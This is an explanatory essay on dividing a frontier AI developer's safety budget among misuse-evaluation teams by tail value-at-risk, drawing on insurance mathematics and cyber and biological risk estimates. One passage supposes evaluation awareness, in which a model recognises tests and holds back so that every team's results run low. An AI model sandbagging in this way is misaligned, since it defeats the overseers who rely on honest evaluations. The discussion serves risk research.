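# Sharing a frontier model's safety budget by tail value-at-risk, and what the rule does to evaluation teams

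## What is being shared, and what the tail rule says

Insurers and banks use tail value-at-risk allocation to divide one total risk figure among the parts of a business. Each part's share is its average loss in the outcomes where the business as a whole does worst. A line of insurance that loses nothing for decades and then nearly bankrupts the company therefore gets a much larger share than one that loses a little every year.

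The same arithmetic works wherever losses from several sources add up to a total. It could apply to safety work at a company that builds an advanced AI model. Separate teams there may test the model for different dangers, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and they share a fixed amount of money, staff and computing time. Using tail value-at-risk to divide these resources among the teams is still hypothetical, so the case for or against it rests on mathematics, invented examples and what happened in other fields that tied money to measured risk.

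### The model, its tests and the risk that remains

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model roughly as capable as any in existence when its developer trains it. A model that counted as frontier two years ago usually no longer does. The leading models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, which makes them useful to nearly everyone, including people with bad intentions.

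Catastrophic misuse means a person using such a model to cause very large-scale harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common risk limits across companies, defines misuse as any risk in which an AI system helps a human actor cause harm. Its risk models separate harm that would happen without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible, and attribute only the additional harm to the AI model. Accidents, and harm that a model causes without anyone intending it, are different problems. A domain is a kind of misuse that a developer tests for separately. Common domains include biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

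A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum on practice among the AI developers that belong to this industry body, describes three approaches. Evaluators can compare a new model's scores on standard tests with those of an older model that the developer judged safe enough to release. They can also pick something experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a pathogen, and check whether the model removes it. The most direct approach is to simulate much of an attack from end to end, with novices attempting the steps with and without the model, and measure how much access raises their success rate. Automated tests run quickly but often give only partial insight. Studies with human participants need experts and more time, so a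 team with more money can gather better evidence as well as more of it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has run its evaluations and put safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A model can score high on a dangerous capability and still have low residual risk if the safeguards work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' published safety frameworks list the safeguards a developer must install once a model reaches a given capability, and others require a second assessment of overall risk with the safeguards in place.

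### An illustrative example

Suppose one model creates three misuse risks, and at most one event happens in any year. Losses are in billions of dollars of harm a year. The figures are illustrative round numbers, not estimates.

| Domain | Probability in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Cyber | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
| Chemical | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

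In 96.8% of years there are no attacks. Cyberattacks are ten times as frequent as biological attacks, but a biological attack does twenty times as much damage as a cyberattack. Dividing a budget by expected loss would give about 65% to biological attacks, 32% to cyberattacks and 3% to chemical attacks, whereas dividing it by frequency would give biological attacks the smallest share.

### Three things called a safety budget

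The phrase "safety budget" covers three quite different objects, and a percentage share means something different in each.

Insurers share out a risk charge. An insurer has to hold capital against bad years, capital is expensive, and head office assigns the cost to the lines of business that make the capital necessary. Panjer (2001), in *Measurement of Risk, Solvency Requirements and Allocation of Capital within Financial Conglomerates*, defends the tail rule as a fair way of assigning solvency costs to their sources. Some proposals for AI have the same form. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would impose "AI Safety Buffers" on deployed models, and one of its measures multiplies a model's training compute by a factor for its autonomy and a factor for its reach. A higher score is a burden, and the paper compares it to the risk-weighted assets of the Basel banking rules, under which riskier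 lending obliges a bank to hold more capital.

In a spending budget, by contrast, a larger share of the money, staff or computing time is a benefit. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, distributes counter-terrorism grants among urban areas, 490.4 million dollars in 2012 and 587.0 million in 2014. Xu (2021), in *TMV-Based Capital Allocation for Multivariate Risks*, treats this as the same kind of problem as an insurer's division of capital. The two may be alike mathematically, but a city wants a larger grant, whereas the head of an insurance line wants a smaller charge.

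Lastly, a developer might set a risk allowance, the amount of residual risk that a domain may carry. The limits in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* are of this kind and use expected harm as the unit for misuse. Whoever works under an allowance will again welcome a larger one, since it leaves room to release a model with fewer safeguards, but the allowance doesn't fund any work.

In insurance, the tail rule gives managers a reason to make their units look safe. An evaluation team's budget is usually funding, so the same rule gives its manager the opposite incentive, because the team gets more resources when its domain looks dangerous.

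### The rule in words and symbols

Write $X_i$ for the year's loss in domain $i$ and $S = X_1 + \dots + X_n$ for the total. Assume that losses vary continuously, so that no single value of $S$ has a positive probability, and choose a confidence level $\alpha$, say 99%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss at the edge of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S) = \inf\{s : \Pr(S \le s) \ge \alpha\}.$$

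The total loss exceeds the 99% VaR in one year out of a hundred, but VaR doesn't measure how large the loss is in that year. In the example, the 99% VaR is 50, the loss from a cyberattack, and it would still be 50 if a biological attack did ten times the damage.

Tail value-at-risk (TVaR) repairs this by averaging over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(S) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(S)\,du = E[S \mid S \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S)].$$

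Tail value-at-risk here is the average total loss in the worst 1% of years. It is also called expected shortfall, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and conditional tail expectation (CTE). Definitions under these names agree when losses are continuous but can differ otherwise.

The tail contribution of domain $i$ is its own average loss in those same years:

$$C_i = E[X_i \mid S \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S)].$$

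The condition is on the total loss, so a year that is terrible for one domain adds nothing to that domain's contribution unless the year is also among the worst overall. One could compute the contributions by simulating 100,000 possible years, sorting them by total loss, keeping the worst 1,000, and averaging each domain's loss over those 1,000. Because the domain losses add up to the total in every year, their averages add up to TVaR. *Risk aggregation with FGM copulas* (2022) gives the same formula and the same sum in insurance notation.

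The tail contribution $C_i$ can also be derived by scaling losses. Multiplying every loss in domain $i$ by $1+h$, for some small $h$, while leaving the other domains alone raises TVaR by approximately $h \times C_i$. The tail contribution is therefore the derivative of total risk with respect to the scale of the domain. Using this derivative as the share is called Euler allocation, after Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The theorem guarantees that the derivatives sum to the total for any smooth risk measure that, like TVaR, doubles when all losses double.

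The example violates the continuity assumption because its total loss takes only four values. Cyberattack years all have a loss of 50, but only some of them fall inside the worst 1%, so the conditional averages need a correction at the edge of the tail.

### Where the rule came from

The Euler principle is older than its use with TVaR, and Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, reviews the main ways people arrived at it. In 1996, Litterman used marginal contributions to find where an investment portfolio's risk was concentrated and which positions would hedge it. Tasche's own argument, from 1999, concerns performance, measured by dividing each bank unit's expected profit by the risk charged to it. If a unit's ratio is higher than the whole bank's, expanding that unit slightly should raise the bank's ratio. Tasche proved that, for smooth risk measures,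 the derivative is the only risk charge that meets this condition whatever profits the units expect.

Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, used game theory, treating the units as players who save capital by pooling their risks and must split the saving fairly. Denault's answer is the Aumann–Shapley value, which divides a joint cost according to marginal costs and leads here to the same derivative. Kalkbrener (2005), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, proved that a short list of axioms singles out one allocation, and that a risk measure admits such an allocation only if it scales with the losses and pooling never increases the measured risk. TVaR meets both conditions, but VaR can violate the second. By 2002 Tasche had already written that VaR "cannot be considered a sound methodology for allocating economic capital", and had proposed a general way to attribute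 expected shortfall to the parts of a portfolio.

Support for Euler allocation was never unanimous. Tasche's review cites Schwaiger, who objected in 2006 that the method does not suit large institutions with decentralised risk management, and Gründl and Schmeiser, who argued in 2007 that insurers do not need to allocate capital at all. Bauer and Zanjani modelled a profit-maximising institution with costly capital and found that the best allocation rule depends heavily on the institutional setting. Their finding is directly relevant to a proposal to apply an insurance company's rule to a testing programme.

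While the theorists argued over justification, actuaries looked for cases in which they could write the contributions down exactly. Panjer did so for losses that follow a joint normal distribution. With $\mu_i$ for a unit's mean loss and $\mu_S$ for the mean of the total,

$$C_i - \mu_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\,\bigl(\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(S) - \mu_S\bigr).$$

If two lines of business have mean losses of zero, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a correlation of 0.5, their combined TVaR at 99% is 7.05. The first line receives 29% of this and the second 71%. Panjer also applied the formula to a real company with ten lines, which would have needed $62.02 million of capital as separate firms but needed $27.24 million together. One line received 46% of the combined capital, and two received slightly negative shares because they tended to do well when the rest of the company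 did badly. A misuse domain cannot have a negative tail contribution, because harm from an attack is never below zero.

When losses are normal, the shares (measured above the mean) don't depend on the confidence level and match those from a simple covariance calculation. The tail rule's shares can differ from these only when losses are not normal. *TVaR-based capital allocation with copulas* (Bargès, Cossette and Marceau, 2009) gives exact formulas for claims that follow exponential distributions, or mixtures of them, and depend on one another through a copula, a function that joins separate loss distributions into a joint one. The paper uses the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern (FGM) copula because it keeps the algebra manageable, though it can express only fairly weak dependence. For other copulas, the paper gives approximations. Misuse losses are even further from normal, with nothing in most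 years and enormous losses in a few, so a developer would probably have to simulate or enumerate outcomes.

### How near existing AI proposals come

The AI literature already uses tail measures to describe total risk. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) defines VaR and expected shortfall for losses from AI. Dividing the total is a separate step, and two proposals come close to it.

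The Delegation Risk Framework, an online project on budgeting the risk of AI systems, has an undated page called *Euler Allocation*. Its example is an AI research organisation whose board tolerates 10 million dollars of harm a year. Research and engineering receive 4 million each and operations 2 million. Engineering passes 2 million to code generation, which splits it among a coordinator (500,000), a generator (800,000), a verifier (400,000) and a human checkpoint (300,000). In the vocabulary above, this budget is a risk allowance. The parts sum to the whole at each level, as in Euler allocation, but the amounts are assigned by hand, without a loss distribution or derivatives. The example therefore illustrates the bookkeeping of Euler allocation more than the rule itself.

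The page also cautions that Anthropic grades its models by AI Safety Levels, and these tiers lack the continuous differentiability that Euler allocation requires. If a domain's danger grows by 1%, its tier almost always stays the same, so the derivative is zero, and at the boundary between two tiers there is no derivative. A companion page, *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, concludes that AI safety still has to develop risk measures that scale properly. That seems slightly off for misuse, because TVaR already scales properly once somebody has expressed the losses in dollars or deaths. The field still needs a way to get from a test result, or a tier, to a distribution of losses.

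Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors a deployed AI system and continually re-estimates its risk. They split the risk among datasets, hardware and models, and set a maximum allowable risk for each, written $B^{(D)}$, $B^{(H)}$ and $B^{(M)}$. These limits are also allowances, but they differ from the tail rule in two ways. First, the total budget is the sum of the three limits, so there is no formula for dividing a total fixed in advance. Second, Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm. On that measure, a 1-in-500 chance of losing 1,000 billion dollars in a year equals a certain loss of 2 billion. TVaR at 99% is 200 billion for the gamble and 2 billion for the certain loss. They call their split operational and do not present it as a causal account of where harm comes from.

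Neither proposal divides funding among evaluation teams or allocates a budget among misuse domains. Two searches of research preprints found no AI developer that uses TVaR to allocate any of the three kinds of budget. This is weak evidence that none does, because the searches did not cover company websites or the news, and a company could use the rule internally without publishing it. Public frameworks give some further reason to doubt that any developer uses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, criticised its talk of "acceptable" risk as vague, and urged it to state a maximum for each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. A developer that has not put numbers on both cannot calculate the tail risk that TVaR would divide.

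## Modelling the misuse losses of a single model

To turn test results into a distribution of losses, a developer has to choose a unit of harm, write down scenarios, estimate how much damage attackers would do without AI, estimate how much the model adds, and subtract what the safeguards stop. Researchers have done most of these steps for cyber misuse and some of them for biological misuse. Their estimates are still too rough to settle a budget, and more often cover average harm than the tail.

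### Choosing a unit of harm

Tail contributions add up only if every domain measures its losses in the same unit. Cyberattacks mostly cost money, whereas biological attacks mostly kill people, so adding their losses requires putting a price on a death. Definitions of catastrophe do this implicitly when they set one threshold in deaths and another in dollars. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey about disease outbreaks that used much higher thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri,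 Graham and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 272 AI experts, gives a third definition.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage in dollars | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 53 | 50 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Parry and colleagues | 100,000 | 1 trillion | 10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | 100 billion | 100,000 |

A developer that borrowed one of these thresholds would be choosing a price per death, although nobody meant them as exchange rates, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. In the illustrative example, a biological attack costs 1,000 billion dollars, which is 100,000 deaths at 10 million dollars each. At 100,000 dollars each, the same deaths would cost 10 billion, less than the loss from a single cyberattack, and the expected loss from biological attacks would drop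 from 2 billion dollars a year to 0.02 billion.

A developer could avoid the price by counting only whether an event crosses the legal threshold. That may suit a risk allowance stated as a probability, but it suits TVaR badly. TVaR adds the size of extreme losses to VaR, and this method would count an attack that kills 51 people the same as one that kills five million. The law doesn't settle which method to use either. According to Jackson and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

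### How SaferAI modelled cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk management for AI, published the most detailed attempt so far in December 2025. The general method is in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each scenario $s$, expected annual harm is a product of four factors, each of which may depend on how well AI performs on a benchmark, written $b$:

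$$R_s(b) = N_s(b)\,A_s(b)\,P_s(b)\,D_s(b).$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage from a success. Setting $b=0$ gives the baseline without useful AI. If an attacker gets past the safeguards with probability $q_s$, the harm the model adds is roughly

$$q_s\,\bigl[R_s(b)-R_s(0)\bigr].$$

In an illustrative case, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs 5 million dollars, so the baseline expected harm is 100 million dollars a year. A model brings in 20 more groups, lets each group make twelve attempts and raises the success rate to 3%. Expected harm rises to 216 million because these modest increases multiply. The model has added 116 million, and safeguards that stop three in four attackers would cut that addition to 29 million.

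Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They wrote nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so $P$ is a product of probabilities, each conditional on the step before. A Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, links the factors, with the benchmark results at its root.

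The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, an estimator looked at a benchmark task and judged what the factor would be if attackers had AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers then fitted a probability curve to each estimate and drew thousands of samples to get a distribution for the total.

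With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The LLM estimators' rationale was that current tools would slow skilled attackers down, which is possible. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, and some of the apparent fall is an artefact of this, because trimming the long upper end of a skewed range lowers its average regardless of how AI affects attackers.

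In the small-company scenario, where human and LLM estimates could be compared, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as large for the human experts as for the LLM. The human distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile of the simulated values. Human experts also disagree with each other. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared LLM estimates with those of two human panels from an earlier study of malware development, and the human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. One LLM panel came within 5.0 points of the first human panel, which is impressive imitation but weak evidence of accuracy, given the second panel's different estimates.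 Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

A more basic obstacle to using these results in the tail rule is that the simulated distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average annual harm, while TVaR requires the distribution of annual harm itself. Even if the experts agreed exactly on the average, it could come from a steady yearly loss or from a rare catastrophe, which has a far higher TVaR.

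Insurers have a standard way to supply the missing part, and Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) bring it to AI in *Dark Speculation*. In a compound Poisson process, the total loss up to time $t$ is

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i,$$

where $N(t)$ is now the random number of events and $Z_i$ the random loss from each. To simulate a year, one draws the number of successful attacks, draws a loss for each and adds them up. SaferAI's first three factors would supply the average number of attacks. Its damage factor would have to become a full distribution of losses per attack, and Murray and colleagues themselves recommend modelling the tail of that distribution separately, because people find rare extremes hard to estimate by intuition.

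### What forecasters expect from biological misuse

Biology has far fewer past attacks to learn from, so the estimates rely more on judgement. In July 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs had certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's horizon scan for winter 2025–26 reported that LLMs from three companies already outperformed human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. A memo by the Forecasting Research Institute also concluded that the experts had underestimated current models.

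By contrast, an experiment with real laboratory work found no sign that LLMs helped novices. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several LLMs from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the LLM group. That is about five people against four, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

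Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result, and the median guesses were 12% and 27%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, did best, and virologists did worst. After seeing the outcome, the 65 who answered again lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of these forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1% before the results and covered a much narrower range afterwards, partly because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

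The 0.2% happens to match the biological probability in the illustrative example, but it also includes laboratory accidents and attacks in which AI plays no part. The conditional forecasts are closer to what a developer needs. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median risk would be 0.7%. If only 5% succeeded with LLMs, it would be 0.3%. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is an estimate of the uplift from all models of that capability together, and a single developer is responsible for only part of it.

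*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a test result to estimate expected harm. It supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about 100 billion dollars. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The paper's expected loss is 50 times the illustrative example's, mainly because the paper assumes a much worse event.

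The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives even higher probabilities. Its experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks between late 2025 and late 2030 at 21.0%, or 12% if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. Spread evenly over five years, these are about 4.6% and 2.5% a year. The survey treats biological, chemical and cyber misuse as one category, so nobody can use it to divide a budget among them. Its figures are also much higher than another expert forecast, quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), of a 0.3% chance of any AI-related catastrophe by 2030. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. Saeri and colleagues note that one earlier forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as requiring 800 million deaths, while their survey required one million.

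### The scenarios nobody has written

The accuracy of an average over known scenarios depends on which scenarios are listed, and the tail rule is especially sensitive to a missing extreme. SaferAI favoured scenarios that had been common in the past and removed those it considered unrealistic. This is sensible for estimating typical losses, but it leaves out the unprecedented attacks that could cause most of the losses in the worst 1% of years. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

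The remedy proposed in *Dark Speculation* resembles an exercise that American insurers already carry out. Under a federal terrorism-insurance programme, the government describes an imaginary attack in great detail, and the insurers report what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with the wind blowing north-east. Under the proposal, one group would describe AI catastrophes in similar detail, underwriters would assign each a probability and a distribution of losses, and decision-makers would combine the results. Repeating the cycle would gradually add events that nobody had previously imagined.

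Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping scenario writers independent of underwriters. At a developer, an evaluation team could propose scenarios for its domain while somebody else quantified them. Underwriters have no claims history for most of these events. The procedure cannot show that the list of scenarios is complete, but it does let outsiders see and point out omissions.

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the remaining obstacles to such models. Participants thought that many current estimates are lower bounds, because any model covers only some scenarios. These underestimates can distort an allocation, since there is no reason to expect every domain's estimate to be too low by the same proportion. Cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attack steps, while chemical and biological misuse have no equivalent. Cybersecurity could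 therefore receive a larger share just because its modellers found more ways for things to go wrong.

Most models are also static. They represent one attack against one set of defences, while real attackers and defenders adapt within hours and from month to month. Validation is even harder, because the catastrophes have not happened and the purpose is to prevent them. The workshop's partial answers were to check single steps with controlled trials, test how much results change with the inputs, and run several models with different structures. Models that produce different estimates of total damage may still rank the same safeguard as most helpful. But dividing a budget in proportion to risk requires estimates of how large the risk is in each domain, so ranking the domains is not enough.

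### Why one model makes the risks move together

Many risk models treat their uncertain quantities as independent because estimating the correlations is laborious. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations to estimate, and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption of independence rarely justified for AI. Their example is that a model good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too.

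The same reasoning extends across domains, because developers improve a model's general reasoning and its ability to carry out long tasks, and both help attackers of every kind. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences in benchmark scores among roughly a hundred public models. Those benchmarks covered ordinary skills such as mathematics and coding, and the evidence for dangerous skills is thinner. During 2025, scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to between 55% and 60%, around the time that LLMs overtook experts on the virology test. This is consistent with a common factor but doesn't establish one, because both scores could have risen for separate reasons.

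Shared safeguards are a more direct cause. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can enable both cyberattacks and weapons development, so a filter or other protection at the level of the model can reduce many risks at once. If that protection fails, the risks also rise at once. Let $F$ equal 1 in a year when the safeguards fail, which happens with probability $f$, and 0 otherwise. Let $Y_i$ be the loss that domain $i$ would suffer after a failure, with mean $m_i$, and suppose that losses occur only then. Even if attackers in different domains have nothing to do with one another, so that the $Y_i$ are independent of each other and of $F$, the losses $X_i = F\,Y_i$ have covariance

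$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = f(1-f)\,m_i m_j,$$

which is positive whenever failure is possible but not certain.

Theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be a failure of this kind. A thief can run the model on other computers, outside the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can correct a faulty filter within days but cannot recall stolen weights, so losses would be linked across years as well as across domains.

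The illustrative example allows at most one event a year, so a biological attack rules out a cyberattack in the same year, and the covariance between the two losses is slightly negative. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves out years with losses in several domains, and those years may change the tail contributions considerably.

Testing errors can also be shared. Participants at the workshop worried about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently than it would in use. A model that holds back whenever it detects a test could make every team's results too low at the same time. More ordinary causes also lead to underestimates. SaferAI's network takes as its input the hardest task an AI system can solve in a single try, but an attacker can try many times. A benchmark that the best models have nearly completed cannot measure further progress.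 Tests can also overestimate risk, as when good answers on a virology test do not lead to success in the laboratory. Using LLMs as estimators adds another shared source of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (2026) uses several AI models to update forecasts of biological and cyber risk every week, which would help a developer keep its inputs current. Jackson and colleagues object to relying on such estimators without outside checks, because the estimators are the same class of system as the models being assessed.

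### When the losses do not add up

The tail rule starts by adding up the losses from each domain, but attacks in different domains can affect each other's losses. A group that releases a pathogen and disables hospital computers in the same week would probably do more harm than the two attacks would a year apart. The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum, since a factory that a cyberattack has already shut down cannot lose the same output again to a chemical release.

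Suppose a cyberattack alone costs 50 billion dollars, a biological attack alone costs 1,000 billion, and both together cost 1,300 billion. The extra 250 billion belongs to neither domain. Dividing it equally, as the Shapley value from game theory would, raises the cyber loss in that event from 50 to 175 billion. Dividing it in proportion to the separate losses raises the cyber loss only to about 62 billion. Euler allocation can't settle this choice, because it requires every dollar of loss to be assigned to a domain beforehand. A developer could instead treat combined attacks as a separate domain with its own tail contribution, and then decide which team should test for them.

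Murray and colleagues found the problem within a single domain. One of their scenarios ends when a criminal sells stolen passwords, but most of the damage comes later, when the buyer uses them for ransomware, which a different scenario covers. They suggest chaining such models together. The method paper similarly notes that a capability that looks tolerable alone may become dangerous in combination with another, which is a reason to assess capabilities jointly before dividing anything up.

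### Losses with no finite average

Some kinds of loss are so unequal that the largest event outweighs all the others together. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss $Z$ exceeds $z$ is

$$\Pr(Z>z) = \left(\frac{m}{z}\right)^{k}, \qquad z \ge m,$$

where $m$ is the smallest possible loss and $k$ measures how fast large losses become rare. The mean is $km/(k-1)$ when $k$ is above 1. When $k$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. TVaR is then infinite at every confidence level, since it is an average over the part of the distribution that causes the trouble, although VaR stays finite.

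This is a real possibility in two of the three domains. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied deaths in major epidemics over some 2,500 years and found a tail heavy enough to suggest an infinite mean. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated $k$ at about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost in a data breach. Neither result applies directly to misuse of an AI model, because the first study covers natural epidemics rather than attacks and the second counts stolen identities rather than dollars.

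Real losses do have a ceiling, such as the world's population or its wealth. Imposing one makes TVaR finite again, but its value then depends on the ceiling. For a yearly loss with $m$ equal to 1 million dollars and $k = 0.5$, the 99% VaR is 10 billion dollars. If losses cannot exceed 1 trillion, the 99% TVaR is 190 billion. With a ceiling of 100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, it is 1,990 billion. If the other domains' tail contributions stayed at 200 billion, raising the ceiling would increase this domain's share of the total from 49% to 91% without any new evidence about the model.

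A model can also include a ceiling on damage that nobody chose deliberately. For quantities such as damage per attack, SaferAI used a PERT distribution, a bell-like curve with a fixed minimum and maximum, and set the end points by fitting the curve to the experts' ranges. This is reasonable for estimating an average, but in a TVaR calculation the fit would also determine how much damage the worst attack could do.

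Infinite means also weaken the usual argument for pooling risks. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An Unexpected Stochastic Dominance*, proved that if several independent losses follow the same Pareto distribution with $k$ at or below 1, their average is more likely than any single loss to exceed any given threshold above the minimum loss. Spreading exposure evenly over such risks therefore makes a large loss more likely. An insurer can respond by refusing to diversify, but a developer has less choice because a general-purpose model exposes it to all the domains at once.

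## Calculating the tail contributions

A developer who has a joint distribution of losses with a finite average can calculate the tail contributions in a few lines of code. The one trap is that many simulated years can have exactly the same total loss. The results depend heavily on the confidence level and the input probabilities, and much less on how the developer runs the simulation.

### From simulated years to shares

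As outlined in the first section, the developer simulates $N$ years, sorts them by total loss, keeps the worst $w = (1-\alpha)N$ and averages each domain's loss over those. If $x_{i,(j)}$ is the loss of domain $i$ in the $j$-th worst year, the estimate is

$$\hat C_i = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=1}^{w} x_{i,(j)}.$$

In 100,000 simulated years, the illustrative example produces about 200 biological attacks, 2,000 cyberattacks and 1,000 chemical attacks. At a confidence level of 99%, the developer keeps the worst 1,000 years, which consist of all 200 biological years and 800 of the cyber years. The biological contribution is 200 × 1,000 / 1,000, or $200 billion, and the cyber contribution is 800 × 50 / 1,000, or $40 billion. Chemical attacks contribute nothing because no chemical year is among the worst 1,000. TVaR is the sum of these contributions, $240 billion.

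In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) derived TVaR from this sorted average, as the natural answer to how much a portfolio loses on average in its worst cases. A year later, in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, they proved that the estimate converges to the true TVaR as the number of simulated years grows, even where the estimate of VaR never settles. In the example, this happens at a confidence level of 99.8%. Exactly 99.8% of years have a loss of 50 billion or less, so the simulated VaR keeps switching between 50 billion and 1,000 billion however long the simulation runs, while the simulated TVaR settles at 1,000 billion.

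A developer can use the same list of years to divide a domain's share further. Targino, Peters and Shevchenko (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models*, consider a bank that allocates capital to business units and then to types of event within each unit. Applying the Euler rule at both steps gives the same answer as applying it once to every event type in every unit. If a biological team tests separately for viruses and toxins, it should therefore split its share by the worst years for the developer as a whole, which may not be the worst years for biology.

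### Correcting for ties

The conditional average in the first section, $E[X_i \mid S \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(S)]$, is inaccurate when many years share the same total. At 99% the VaR is 50 billion, and 2.2% of years have a loss at least that large. Their average loss is 136 billion, below the true figure of 240 billion, because they include more than the worst 1% of years. Excluding the years that exactly equal the VaR leaves only the biological years, whose average of 1,000 billion is too high.

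Acerbi and Tasche's correction subtracts the excess, so that tied years count only as far as they fit into the tail. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, extended it to contributions. Writing $v$ for the VaR, and $\mathbf 1_{\{S>v\}}$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the total exceeds $v$ and 0 otherwise,

$$C_i = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Bigl( E\bigl[X_i\,\mathbf 1_{\{S>v\}}\bigr] + \bigl(\Pr(S\le v)-\alpha\bigr)\,E[X_i \mid S=v] \Bigr).$$

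The first term covers all the years worse than the VaR, and the second fills the rest of the tail with the average of the years tied at the VaR. In the example, biological years take up 0.2 percentage points of the 1% tail. That leaves 0.8 for cyber years, which make up 2% of all years, so each cyber year gets a weight of 0.4. In a simulation, Tasche would include each tied year with probability 0.4. Giving every tied year a weight of 0.4 produces the same average with less noise.

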